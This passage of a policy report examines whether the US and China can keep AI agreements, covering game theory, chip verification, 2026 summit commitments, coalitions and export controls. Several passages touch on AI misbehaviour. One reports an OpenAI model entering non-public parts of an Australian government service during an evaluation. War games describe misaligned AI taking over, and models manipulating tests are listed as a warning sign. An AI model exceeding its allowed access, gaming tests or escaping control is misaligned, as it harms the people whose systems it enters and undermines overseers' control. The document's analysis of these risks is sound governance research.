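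Forbidden techniques are harder to deal with. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion wanted to stop researchers from sharing them, which would keep them from most companies. But the participant also proposed placing American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories, so both governments would still learn the techniques and could use them in secret. A ban on sharing would also make it harder for outside experts to check whether AI systems were safe. It may be better to keep the permitted level of AI fairly close to what developers could achieve, so that capabilities would jump less if the agreement collapsed, though AI would then advance faster while the agreement lasted.

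Safety research should come early in the agreement, with enough compute to do it properly. The AI Futures Project has run about ten war games that began with the United States and China already leaning towards a deal. In roughly two of them, Kokotajlo recalls, the players restricted compute so severely that they made little progress on alignment in several years. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, developers raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI systems took over. The games reflect the players' guesses and can't show how often this would happen.

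## Can two rivals keep an AI agreement with no court or agency to enforce it?

Two rival governments can keep an agreement without an outside enforcer if each expects the other to notice cheating quickly and respond in a way that leaves the cheater worse off. Game theory can be used to estimate roughly how quickly they must notice. For AI, that estimate holds only if neither side can win permanently by cheating before the other notices.

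### When compliance pays

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or cheat without knowing what the other will do. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit AI training. In each round, which could be a month or a year, each government either complies or cheats. Its payoff depends on both choices:

- *T* if it cheats while the other complies
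- *R* if both comply
- *P* if both cheat
- *S* if it complies while the other cheats

*T* is the best outcome for a government, followed by *R*, *P* and *S*. In a single round, each government does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Both therefore cheat and get *P*, although both prefer *R*.

Repetition can change this. Suppose each government complies until it finds the other cheating, and then never complies again. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the current one. A payoff two rounds away then counts for *d*² of its value, and so on. A government that always complies gets

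*R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − *d*).

If the other side needs *k* rounds to find out, a cheat gets *T* for *k* rounds and *P* in every round after that:

[*T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *P* *d*ᵏ] / (1 − *d*).

Compliance pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) gives

*R* ≥ *T* − *d*ᵏ(*T* − *P*),

which rearranges to

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. The longer cheating goes unnoticed, the more a government has to care about the future to be better off complying.

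| Rounds before the other side finds out (*k*) | Lowest *d* at which compliance pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

The weight *d* depends on how likely the agreement is to last, as well as on patience. If there is a 10% chance each round that a war over Taiwan or a new president will end the agreement anyway, *d* can't be higher than 0.9, and the agreement in the example can tolerate a delay of six rounds at most. A known expiry date is worse, because neither side has a reason to comply in the last round, so neither has a reason to comply in the round before it, and so on back to the first round, so in theory neither side ever complies. Real governments seem to be less ruthless than this, since Russia mostly kept to New START's numerical limits until the treaty expired.

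Complying can be the better choice even when detection is uncertain. In the example, if *d* is 0.9 and cheating is equally likely to be discovered in every round, a chance of about 11% per round is enough. But if a single report of a breach ended the agreement, false alarms in 2% of months would end it after about four years on average. A real agreement would therefore need a milder first response than ending cooperation forever, though a milder response also deters less.

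The threat in this model is at least believable, because a government that catches its rival cheating only has to stop complying, which it would want to do anyway. But under the AI 2040 plan's mutually assured compute destruction, it would have to invite the loss of its own data centres.

### When a cheat could win for good

The result assumes that a cheating government's payoff eventually falls from *T* to *P*. If a few months of secret work produced a superintelligence that gave its owner lasting control, there would be no later rounds in which the rival could punish the cheating. The cheating government would keep receiving *T* or more, so complying would never be the better choice, however patient the government was.

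If a cheat has only a chance *w* of winning before the other side finds out, and keeps receiving *T* if it does, the condition becomes

(1 − *w*)*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

In the example, a 20% chance of winning raises the required *d* from 0.5 to 0.63 when detection takes one round, and from 0.84 to 0.89 when it takes four. If the chance of winning is above 50%, no value of *d* is high enough. If the winner received 100 in every later round instead of 5, a chance of just over 2% would tempt even a perfectly patient government to break the agreement.

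Each rival therefore has to detect the other's dash to superintelligence before it succeeds, which is much harder than what the simple model requires. In the original example, a government that valued each year at 80% of the year before could tolerate a three-year delay, because 0.8³ is about 0.51. But on the estimates in the previous section, an intelligence explosion that began after several years of chip accumulation might take two to seven weeks. The 90-day updates to the chip register in the draft by Scher and colleagues would come too late to stop it. They might be quick enough to catch a secret data centre, which takes much longer to build.

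A government would see no benefit in breaking the agreement to build advanced AI first if it shared Kokotajlo's view that such AI would probably turn on its makers. Persuading leaders of this could reduce the need for inspections but not remove it, because each government would also have to believe that the other was persuaded.

The payoff *S* doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects whether a government will risk signing. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), by Shlomit Wagman, argues that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too. Wagman is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering.

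### How quickly could each side notice?

Large-scale AI training is easier to monitor than most software because, as Scher and colleagues point out, it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Researchers have proposed several kinds of check, listed below with a rough judgement of how ready each one is.

| Check | What it can show | Does it need the other side's consent? | Readiness in late 2026 |
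|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | That a large data centre exists or is growing | No | In use |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how heavily a site is running | Only for meter readings and grid records | Basic tools exist |
| Chip register | How many chips each owner should have | Yes, for a complete one | Sales records exist, but no joint register |
| Inspected data centres | Whether the chips match the register | Yes | Long practised at nuclear sites, but not for AI |
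| Attestation devices | What kind of work the chips are doing | Yes | Early prototypes |
| Open research records | What developers are trying to build | Yes | Limited trials with companies |

Attestation devices are hardware built into a chip or attached to it. They would produce a signed record of the chip's activity, which inspectors could compare with what the owner had declared. Ideally, an inspector could confirm that a data centre was only serving an existing model to customers, not training a new one, without seeing the model or the customers' data. Chip monitoring in the draft by Scher and colleagues starts with telling these two uses apart, so it depends heavily on whether such devices, or inspectors doing the same job by hand, are reliable.

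A government could withdraw its consent to the checks inside its data centres, as it can with nuclear inspections, but this would be obvious. If the agreement treated a refusal to admit inspectors as a breach in itself, the other side would know within days that something was wrong, even if it didn't know what.

Most of the inside checks are not ready. Friedman reports that many essential systems do not yet exist, according to the AI 2040 plan's own assessment of verification. Core work on physical inspection, the integrity of reports and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. The same is true of work on side channels, the unintended signals through which monitoring equipment might leak a data centre's secrets. Yet the scenario allows roughly three years to go from immature prototypes to enforcement covering about 99% of the world's AI compute.

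Scher and colleagues are more optimistic, writing in 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments put it into effect at once. Both assessments can be right, because where the devices are missing, the draft relies on people with continuing access to the chips. Relying on people makes the agreement quicker to start but more intrusive, and so harder for governments to sign.

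The best evidence on how inside checks work in practice comes from a trial with willing companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently reviewed risks at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. METR's researchers had to justify each question in advance by explaining how it related to misalignment. They could ask, for example, whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, but they couldn't ask for a detailed description of how a company trained its models. Lawyers and communications staff went over the answers, and for months only a small group inside METR could see and discuss all the material. METR's first exercise with someone embedded in a company involved one employee for three weeks.

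These companies were all willing participants, and none was a foreign rival. An American team in a Chinese laboratory would presumably get less cooperation, and a Chinese team in California certainly would. Companies could be more forthcoming if the law required it, but a process that takes months with volunteers is much too slow to catch a two-week dash.

The AI 2040 plan proposes publishing nearly all research as it happens and even letting outsiders run the experiments that a company's own researchers can run. Planned Obsolescence argues that checking compliance would then be almost trivial, because researchers at competing companies would have the knowledge and motive to complain. Outsiders would also no longer need to know in advance what to ask. But openness reveals only what happens at declared sites, so the two governments would still need satellites, intelligence services and a chip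 register to look for undeclared ones.

The main drawback of monitoring is probably the exposure of secrets, which are worth far more than the equipment would cost. The estimate of $500,000 for 16 H100s implies a price of about $31,000 a chip, so the chips in a data centre of 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion. If monitoring devices added 1% to that, they would cost $31 million. Planned Obsolescence accepts that total transparency would wipe out most of the companies' intellectual property and a large part of the American lead, and expects governments to settle for more limited transparency, with outside auditors. Scher and colleagues also list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their proposal.

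### Does verification remove the need for trust?

Friedman is right that governments would still have to trust declarations, devices and inspectors under such schemes, which supporters sometimes call trustless. For example, if a register leaves out some chips from the start, perfect monitoring of the rest won't reveal them.

The usual reply is that verification only has to reduce the need for trust. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each government would also use its own intelligence services, so neither would have to trust an agency's findings. The two governments could design monitoring devices together, and each could take apart a random sample from every batch. Wagman argues that perfect verification is impossible and also unnecessary, provided that cheating is detectable and its consequences are serious enough to make compliance the rational choice. The repeated-game model supports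 her argument, at least where neither side can win outright by cheating, because a modest chance of discovery in each round is enough to deter cheating if the agreement is worth keeping.

Friedman's deeper objection is that monitoring, however good, can show that a government has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. In the game, this means that *T*, *R* and *P* change over time. Suppose progress in AI raised *T*, the reward for cheating while the other side complies, from 5 to 9 and left the other payoffs the same. If detection took four rounds, the lowest *d* at which compliance is worthwhile would rise from 0.84 to 0.93. An agreement that was self-enforcing when the two presidents signed it could stop being so even if the monitoring never failed.

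Friedman therefore prefers to start with narrow, reversible commitments. These could include advance notice of certain activities, limited access to declared civilian data centres, shared tests for specific dangerous abilities and crisis hotlines. Smaller commitments leave less to gain by cheating, which makes the condition easier to meet, but they also give less protection.

Wagman proposes that the two governments agree on when to slow AI development rather than on how fast it should proceed. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI systems do on their own, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in computing power. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. The agreement would require very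 little of either side at first, so it should be easier to sign than a permanent limit. Keeping it would be difficult later, because the restrictions would apply just when AI was advancing fastest and a secret lead was most valuable. Most of the warning signs would also appear first inside companies, where a foreign government could see them only with consent.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

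The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to limit what they build. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reported that on 24 September, shortly before meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology exactly where it was and that China felt the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice.

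The summit nevertheless produced two commitments that both governments put in writing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the White House and the Chinese State Council. The two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also promised to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

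The U.S. and Chinese texts use different names for the technology. The White House said both sides would call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry said it respected the term (CNA, 2026, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*), but the Chinese text still uses "AI". The difference is harmless in a press release, but in a binding agreement, a rule on "superintelligence" could cover either every chatbot or only systems that don't exist yet.

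In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). More than six weeks after the Washington summit, Bessent still described the dialogue as something the two countries were establishing (Shi and Liu, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, 2026).

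China's public summary did not list model testing among the topics for discussion, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes. Beijing's stated ambitions are broader. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi wanted the two countries to discuss rules that could apply worldwide. Trump rejected that kind of regulation in Shenzhen a few weeks later.

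Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump then told NBC that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This was a change from his position in September, but it is hard to say how large because nobody has said what the guardrails are.

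The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" would start without a human. The first version would restrict a drone that picks its own targets, but the second might not. Neither government has explained how the pledge will work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted a week later.

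| Commitment | Where it appears | What is still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Written statements by both governments, September | The agenda |
| Incident channel | Written statements by both governments, September | What counts as an incident, who staffs the channel and what follows an alert |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's speech, 10 November | Which tests, and how much detail |
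| Minimum guardrails | Trump's NBC interview, 19 November | What "minimum" means |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's CNBC interview, 20 November | Which decisions, and how anyone would check |

### What would survive a crisis in relations

The incident channel is the most promising of the five because it hardly resembles a prisoner's dilemma. If an American model escaped its developer's control and broke into Chinese computers, both governments would want Beijing to know that it was an accident. A government might still hide an incident that was embarrassing or revealed a secret project, but both sides usually gain from a truthful warning, so neither needs an inspector to enforce the agreement.

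In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack, but China might well have suspected one if the model had entered its systems. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China have not agreed on when to notify each other of such incidents or how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

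A channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, according to the Pentagon. The line between them was meant for such moments. An AI channel that technical staff used every week for minor matters would probably work better than one reserved for ministers. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly urges the two governments to get into the habit of talking before they need to.

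The two sides will keep whatever they learn about testing models even if the talks stop. Kyle Chan of Brookings, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggests that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Each side would then have less to lose, and less reason to regret sharing, if relations soured.

The military pledge is weaker. An outsider can't tell whether an officer or a computer approved a strike, so a violation could go undetected until a war and beyond it. With such a long delay *k*, *d*ᵏ is close to zero and the threat of ending cooperation deters nobody. The pledge could still hold, since presidents and generals have their own reasons to keep major operations under human command. But a government that came to believe automation would win a war could abandon the pledge without the other knowing. There are no minimum guardrails yet for a crisis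 to undo.

The dialogue has already survived some friction. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead even though the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips three days earlier. The dialogue might not survive a larger dispute. The AI talks grew out of trade consultations, and the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). BigGo Finance reports that the leaders agreed to maintain the truce, but AsiaOne expects its future to depend on their next meeting, in Miami in mid-December.

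The arrangement also depends heavily on two men. Ng reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That is a poor basis for cooperation in a repeated game, where each side must expect the relationship to outlast its current leaders. Russia kept giving notice of its missile launches after it suspended New START, which suggests that a short written accord on incident warnings would have better prospects. It would be separate from the trade talks, with named staff and agreed thresholds.

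## Can smaller coalitions, or deals made in a crisis, replace global bodies?

A smaller coalition can replace a global body if its members mainly need that body for dealings among themselves. This is true of appeals in trade disputes but not of limits on AI training, because a dangerous model built outside the coalition would threaten its members too. A deal made after a disaster might bring in the powers outside the coalition, but the disaster would have to be bad enough to change their minds and mild enough to recover from.

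### How some governments rebuilt the trade appeals court

In April 2020, four months after the World Trade Organization's (WTO) appeals court stopped working, the European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and others created the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. WTO rules already let two governments settle a dispute by arbitration if both agreed. Members of the arrangement agreed to this in advance, so the loser of a dispute between them can appeal only to arbitrators. Three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear each appeal under much the same rules as the old court and aim to finish within 90 days. Their decision is binding, and the winner can retaliate through the WTO's normal procedures if the loser ignores it.

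By mid-2025 the arrangement covered 57 of the WTO's 166 members (counting the EU and its 27 states separately), including Japan and Britain. Its arbitrators had decided only two appeals by then. In 2022 they mostly upheld a ruling against Colombia's duties on frozen fries from Europe, and in July 2025 they ruled against China, whose courts had stopped owners of mobile-phone patents from suing in other countries. The arrangement probably also affects cases that never reach the arbitrators, since a member can no longer block a ruling by appealing to a court that has no judges. In 2023 China lost a case to Japan over steel duties and accepted the first ruling without appealing.

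The arrangement did not help the EU in its dispute over Indonesian nickel, because Indonesia had not joined. It also repaired only one part of a system that otherwise still worked. The WTO supplied the rules, the lower panels and decades of earlier decisions, but an AI coalition would have to create most of its own equivalents.

The United States' absence matters little when the other members disagree with each other. Europe and Colombia, for example, can settle a dispute over fries without the United States. But no agreement between them would protect either one if an American company trained a model that escaped control.

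### The network of AI institutes

AI's closest equivalent is a network of government institutes that test advanced models, though China is not a member. According to the AI Security Institute (2026), the British member, the network was founded in 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The new name describes a narrower job. Members work on how to measure what a model can do, and their remit does not cover how governments should respond to alarming results.

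The institutes ran three joint testing exercises between late 2024 and mid-2025. In the first, several of them tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, partly to learn whether they would get the same results. They then tested models in ten languages, and later AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, for problems such as leaking sensitive information. This work is necessary because governments can't base an agreement on results that differ because institutes used different settings. The network has since published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests.

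The United States still takes part, but its priorities have changed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute, announced that list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. In May, ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reported that the agency had dropped "safety" from the name of its group of outside partners and added the promotion of American AI to the group's work. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but did not release the document or the measures it uses. Without those details, other institutes can't align their tests with the American ones.

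If the United States left, the other nine members would keep their methods and staff. They might also keep some access to American models, because individual institutes have their own agreements with leading developers, as Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London think tank Chatham House. But a company can end that access unless a law requires it, and the US government could press the company to do so.

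### What middle powers can offer or withhold

Middle powers are countries with large economies or diplomatic influence but no AI industry to rival America's or China's. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that they have almost no leverage over either country. Their governments know less about AI than those they want to restrain, and any limits they propose can look like a ploy to catch up. They also fear losing access to American chips and models.

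Leicht gives the example of an American plan to sort countries into three tiers, with only the top tier free to import unlimited advanced AI chips. Leicht argues that if foreign ministries had understood the stakes, India would have opposed its place in the second tier and the EU would have opposed the unequal treatment of its members. Leicht saw little sign of either. This is weak evidence about their ability to bargain, since a government that has not yet tried may still have leverage.

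Some middle powers plainly have leverage. The Netherlands makes the essential chip-printing machines, South Korea makes most of the specialised memory that AI chips need, and the EU can set conditions for selling in its market. Using any of these as a threat would hurt the country's own companies and invite retaliation, so several countries would probably have to act together. Market rules can affect a model that a company wants to sell in Europe, but not one that it uses only inside its own laboratory in California.

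There is less disagreement that middle powers can offer testing expertise, neutral places to negotiate and someone to convene talks. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that these countries increasingly recognise the need to cooperate, and urges Britain to help.

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes both the United States and China, in 2027. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that it can use the position to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs the US and China on board. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

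- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Governments could check whether a company reports incidents or gives independent experts access. The promise that people can always intervene is much harder to verify, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee it for very capable systems.

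The G20 includes the governments that matter most, but its declarations do not bind them. Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* notes that the other members adopted the Johannesburg declaration without American support. They could do so again, but that would leave out most of the leading developers. Any text the United States accepted would have to satisfy a president who had rejected "globalist" AI regulation 11 days before Burnham's announcement.

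Turobov (2025) is more hopeful about the G20. The study analyzed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of race or rivalry in their discussion of AI governance. This may be because the G20 protects cooperation from great-power competition, or because its texts leave out anything members would fight about.

Britain has not settled its own rules. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. Ministers now intend to seek an international agreement before passing a dedicated AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). That order looks risky. A British law on testing would survive a failed summit, but if ministers wait for an international agreement and it fails,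 Britain will have neither the agreement nor the law.

### Several partial agreements instead of one

Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for work on how communities manage shared resources, argued that cities, regions and countries should not wait for a single global treaty to act on climate change. They could try different rules now and learn from each other. For AI, one group of countries might share incident reports while a different group agreed on testing standards or kept common records of chip sales. If one agreement collapsed, the others could continue, just as Russia kept giving notice of missile launches after it stopped participating in New START.

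The comparison with climate is weakest for the most dangerous AI risks. A city that cuts its emissions helps everyone slightly even if its neighbour does nothing, but a careful AI laboratory in London does not make up for a reckless one elsewhere. Overlapping agreements are therefore better suited to fraud, cyberattacks and unsafe products, because each country that improves its defences against these has fewer victims. The agreements are also less independent of one another than they look, because many would need the same few American companies to cooperate.

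### The argument for waiting until something happens

Leicht thinks governments will almost never agree on serious AI rules before a shock. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it wants little from other countries on AI rules. Inspections would also expose secrets that both leading powers guard. Governments disagree about how important AI is, and therefore about what they would give up for an agreement.

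Even a perfect compromise might not last through the negotiations. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law about consumer markets. Once AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from the officials negotiating the law and reopened the early bargains. A global treaty would take years, and AI could change its members' priorities several times before they signed.

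Leicht expects narrow agreements after particular shocks, such as a cyberattack, an engineered disease or a dangerous system falling into the wrong hands. Leicht's model is the Iran nuclear deal, which dealt with one danger from one country. The Washington Naval Treaty shows that rivals can stop a race when it becomes too expensive. Because leaders would make such deals quickly, in late-night meetings, Leicht wants experts to have short proposals ready, written in the language of the ministries that would use them and designed so that leaders could adopt one part without the rest. The Treaty of Versailles is a warning because anger at Germany overrode expert advice.

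The US-China incident channel agreed in September 2026 partly counts against this, because the two governments did not wait for a catastrophe. But the channel is narrow and bilateral and sets no limits on AI development, so it is close to the kind of agreement Leicht thought possible.

### What earlier crises produced

Wilkinson and colleagues likewise think that binding global rules are nearly impossible now and that a crisis could change this. They studied the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19 in detail, and drew more briefly on the Chernobyl nuclear accident.

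| Crisis | What already existed | What followed internationally |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Binding conventions on nuclear accidents |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | The Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks |
| WannaCry, 2017 | National cyber agencies and UN norms | Firmer norms against attacking services such as hospitals |
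| COVID-19, from 2019 | A weakened World Health Organization | A Pandemic Agreement with major gaps and non-binding terms |

The Chernobyl conventions, which cover early warning of nuclear accidents and assistance afterwards, took only five months. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so the negotiators had texts to start from.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 locked files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and held them for ransom. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. A security researcher stopped it that evening by registering a web address. Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority or a plan. Wilkinson and colleagues say the attack clarified that hospitals are off limits, although the UN norms they refer to date from 2015.

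One analysis concludes that the response to the financial crisis worked because four conditions held at once: the harm hit all the major economies, experts understood the cause, capable institutions already existed, and a few officials could act fast. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments disputed the origin of the disease, blamed each other and distrusted the experts, while the World Health Organization had no power to enforce its advice. The pandemic killed more than 7 million people by the official count, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19 to 36 million, but even a disaster of that size did not produce good rules.

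A handful of cases can't show which condition matters most, but the pandemic shows that having an institution is not enough if governments have weakened it. In the financial crisis, some countries with little say in the new rules lost out, which is a good reason for middle powers to prepare now.

### Would an AI disaster lead to a deal?

The AI crisis most like the 2008 financial crisis would freeze payments in America, China and Europe at the same time. If a model escaped from an American laboratory and damaged Chinese power stations, the crisis would look more like COVID-19, with a disputed cause and an obvious country to blame. The crises most likely to produce cooperation may therefore have little to do with losing control of AI. After a financial crash, governments would presumably regulate how banks use AI but not how developers train new models.

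Britain is now a small test of whether a crisis can lead to a global deal. In late November 2026 hackers attacked its Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and Andy Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested they had used AI tools. He ordered a review of every department's cyber defences, much as Britain had looked to its own defences after WannaCry. He already wanted a global AI agreement, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in September in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, and the attack made it more urgent. But the Manchester summit is not until November 2027 (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*), and Wilkinson and colleagues warn that the chance for agreement after a crisis passes as attention moves on.

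A worse problem with relying on a crisis is that the first very large AI disaster might be the last. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 60% chance of a serious but recoverable disaster before an irreversible one, a 50% chance that it leads to a deal, and a 50% chance that the deal covers the danger that comes next. The chance that all three happen is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.

Preparation can raise the second and third numbers but not the first. Even the Chernobyl conventions, which were remarkably fast, took five months, and that would be far too slow for an intelligence explosion that lasted only weeks. Leicht also notes that policymakers are getting used to AI progress, which makes a wake-up call less likely to work.

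Crisis deals also depend on institutions that some governments are weakening. Wilkinson and colleagues want AI institutes to have formal powers in an emergency, but the institutes' network has narrowed its work to the science of measurement. Wilkinson and colleagues also point to spending cuts at the UN. Britain, by contrast, added £500 million in its latest budget for AI testing, cyber defence and protecting public services. A neglected institution may keep its legal powers, but it can't quickly replace experienced staff.

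### Preparations that are useful without a deal

Staff who can test advanced AI models are the safest investment, because their government can use the results in its own hospitals and ministries whether or not anyone signs a treaty. Direct contacts between experts are similarly useful and cost very little. During the WannaCry cyberattack, informal exchanges between companies and officials spread information faster than a negotiated procedure probably would have. Incident reporting also helps at home. Britain's planned cyber security law would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and those reports would be valuable even if no other country shared its own.

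Draft agreements take little effort to write, and they can become useful without a disaster. The United States had a draft ready for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before other governments were willing to agree. Governments adopted the phase-down in 2016 as an amendment to the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

Draft agreements on AI go out of date faster, because better software would soon make any training limit written today too high. A draft would last longer if it specified who can order a pause, which governments they must tell and how soon, but let technical staff update the training limit when the agreement is needed.

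## Do sanctions and chip export controls hold when the coalition behind them splits?

A government can restrict a rival's supply of AI chips without the rival's agreement, so export controls are an obvious choice when treaty talks fail. But they need a coalition, because a buyer refused by one supplier will turn to another. Past coalitions let some restricted goods through, and the longest-lasting one dissolved, but their controls often kept imposing costs after the members fell out.

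### CoCom and its weaker successor

In 1949 the United States and its allies formed the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* describes it as a gentlemen's understanding, not a treaty. It eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Exports of restricted goods to the bloc required unanimous approval, so any member could block another's sale. The United States used this veto most. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it persuaded the others to allow no exceptions, according to the National Academies.

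The veto worked only on sales that members knew about. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with eight computer-guided machines for milling ship propellers, which American officials believed would make Soviet submarines quieter. Toshiba had told Japanese officials that it was exporting a simpler model. CoCom had no inspectors, and the sale became known only because an employee of a Japanese trading company reported it. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) treats the affair as evidence of CoCom's shortcomings. Japan later tightened its export licensing and penalties under heavy pressure from the US Congress.

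The members of CoCom, the Cold War export control committee, closed it on 31 March 1994 because the division it served had ended, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996. In the two years between, the members kept restricting the goods on CoCom's last list under their own national rules.

The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members, including Russia. They agree on a list of sensitive goods and tell each other about some of their exports, but the Arms Control Association notes that they cannot veto each other's sales. *Wassenaar Failure*, an article in the trade magazine American Machinist, reports that in the mid to late 1990s the US government refused nearly half of the applications to sell machine tools to Chinese users, while European governments approved almost all of theirs. Because the US could not block the European sales, China still got its machine tools, and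 American manufacturers became known as unreliable suppliers.

CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement both required unanimity, but this let any CoCom member block a sale, whereas it lets any Wassenaar member block a new control. Russia, as a Wassenaar member, can therefore block additions to the control list, and WorldECR (2024) reports that it is unlikely to vote for its own expulsion. Some members have responded by adopting matching controls outside the arrangement.

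Negotiators of an AI agreement would also have to choose what happens in a deadlock. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a disagreement between the United States and China would block a sale of chip-making equipment, but it would also block a challenge inspection, which would protect the party suspected of a violation.

### Watching North Korea without the UN

The UN's monitoring of sanctions on North Korea ended for a similar reason. The Security Council imposed the sanctions from 2006 onwards without an expiry date, and any permanent member can veto lifting them. But the Panel of Experts, which had investigated violations since 2009, needed its mandate renewed every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal while it was receiving North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. Thirteen of the council's 15 members voted to renew the mandate, and China abstained. The panel closed at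 the end of April, but the sanctions remained in force.

In October 2024, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, created the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to do much the same work.

| | UN panel | Monitoring team |
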